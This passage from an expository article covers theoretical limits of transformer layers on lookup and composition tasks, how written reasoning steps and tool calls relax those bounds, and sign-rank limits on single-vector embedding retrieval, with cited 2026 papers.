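For composition, the layer errs on most random tables, so the lower bound doesn't depend on a few strange inputs that a model never meets. But real tables are easier to compress than random ones. Suppose a table lists the professions of 163,840 people, nine in ten have the same profession, and the rest are spread evenly over 1,000 others. Each entry then carries about 1.5 bits on average, and the whole table carries about 240,000 bits, which is close to what one Kimi K3 layer delivers. The bounds apply to the amount of information in a prompt, and the prompt's length is only a rough guide to that amount.

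Another objection is that language models do not need to be exact. This is a valid objection to the bounds for equality and bracket matching, but not to the bounds for composition, induction heads and most frequent element, so those last three are the ones worth applying to a real model.

Assuming unlimited MLPs makes the lower bounds stronger but the constructions weaker. For example, the construction for sparse averaging needs a look-up table with 41 billion entries. This would not fit into one layer of Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion parameters for each token, or about 1.1 billion per layer.

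Altabaa and colleagues give a sharper example, in which the task is to find the result of applying a list of rearrangements of five objects in order. Any part of the list can be summarized as one of 120 rearrangements, which takes seven bits, so the task is easy under both communication theories. But no constant-depth transformer with ordinary MLPs can solve it for all lengths unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same, and most complexity theorists believe they are different.

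The one-layer bounds weaken quickly when a model writes intermediate steps. For a Kimi K3 layer, each written token adds about 396,000 bits to the communication the simulation requires. After eight written tokens, the argument no longer rules out even composition over the whole vocabulary. In the October comparison, GPT-5 with reasoning turned on solved most of the tasks up to size 128, though not binary addition, bracket matching or one of the lookup tasks. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the bracket failures mainly to their answer format.

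Tools remove the limit in a different way. If a program reads the table from a file and does the lookup, the table never passes through an attention layer, so the size product does not limit the lookup. The model only has to write the correct call and copy the answer. If the table is only in the prompt, the model must first copy it into the program token by token, which is slow but does not need a large layer.

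### Search with one vector per document

Some search systems store one vector per document and rank documents by their dot product with a query vector. Embedding size limits the scores these systems can produce, and adding layers cannot remove that limit. The scores form a table with one row per query and one column per document. If the vectors have d coordinates, this table is the product of two matrices and has rank at most d.

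The number of coordinates an embedding needs depends on the sign rank, the smallest rank of any table of real numbers that is positive for relevant query-document pairs and negative for irrelevant ones. Weller and colleagues show that ranking every relevant document above every irrelevant one for each query takes at least the sign rank minus one coordinates, and that the sign rank itself is always enough. The number of layers in the network that computes the vectors doesn't change these bounds, because the query and the document interact only in the final dot product. A second attention layer helps with composition because it lets tokens exchange information again, but adding a layer here gives the query and the document no further exchange.

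This limit depends on which documents are relevant to which queries. If each query has k relevant documents, the sign rank is at most 2k + 1, however large the collection, so 100 relevant documents per query need only about 200 coordinates. Scores that are robust to small errors need more. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best possible gap between relevant and irrelevant documents requires on the order of k log(n/k) coordinates when queries can ask for any k of the n documents. For k = 100 and a billion documents, k ln(n/k) is about 1,600. Current embedding models have up to about 4,096 coordinates, which is probably enough, although the constant factor is unknown.

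Queries that combine conditions can be much harder. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) consider queries with m conditions, each of which a document can meet in many ways, such as "red or blue, and leather or suede". They prove that for some families of these queries, single vectors need a length exponential in m. Storing many vectors per document, with a total size of order m⁶, is enough.

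The limit does not explain every failure of embedding models. Weller and colleagues wrote a simple test with 46 short documents about what people like and 1,000 queries, each with two correct documents. The best embedding model found fewer than 60 per cent of the correct documents in its top two results, although the models' vectors had at least 1,024 coordinates and 12 are enough to represent the test perfectly. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them together with all 46 documents. Training is again a likely reason for the embedding models' errors. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy* (2026) proves that a good query encoder can be hard to find for a broad class of learning algorithms, even when suitable vectors exist.
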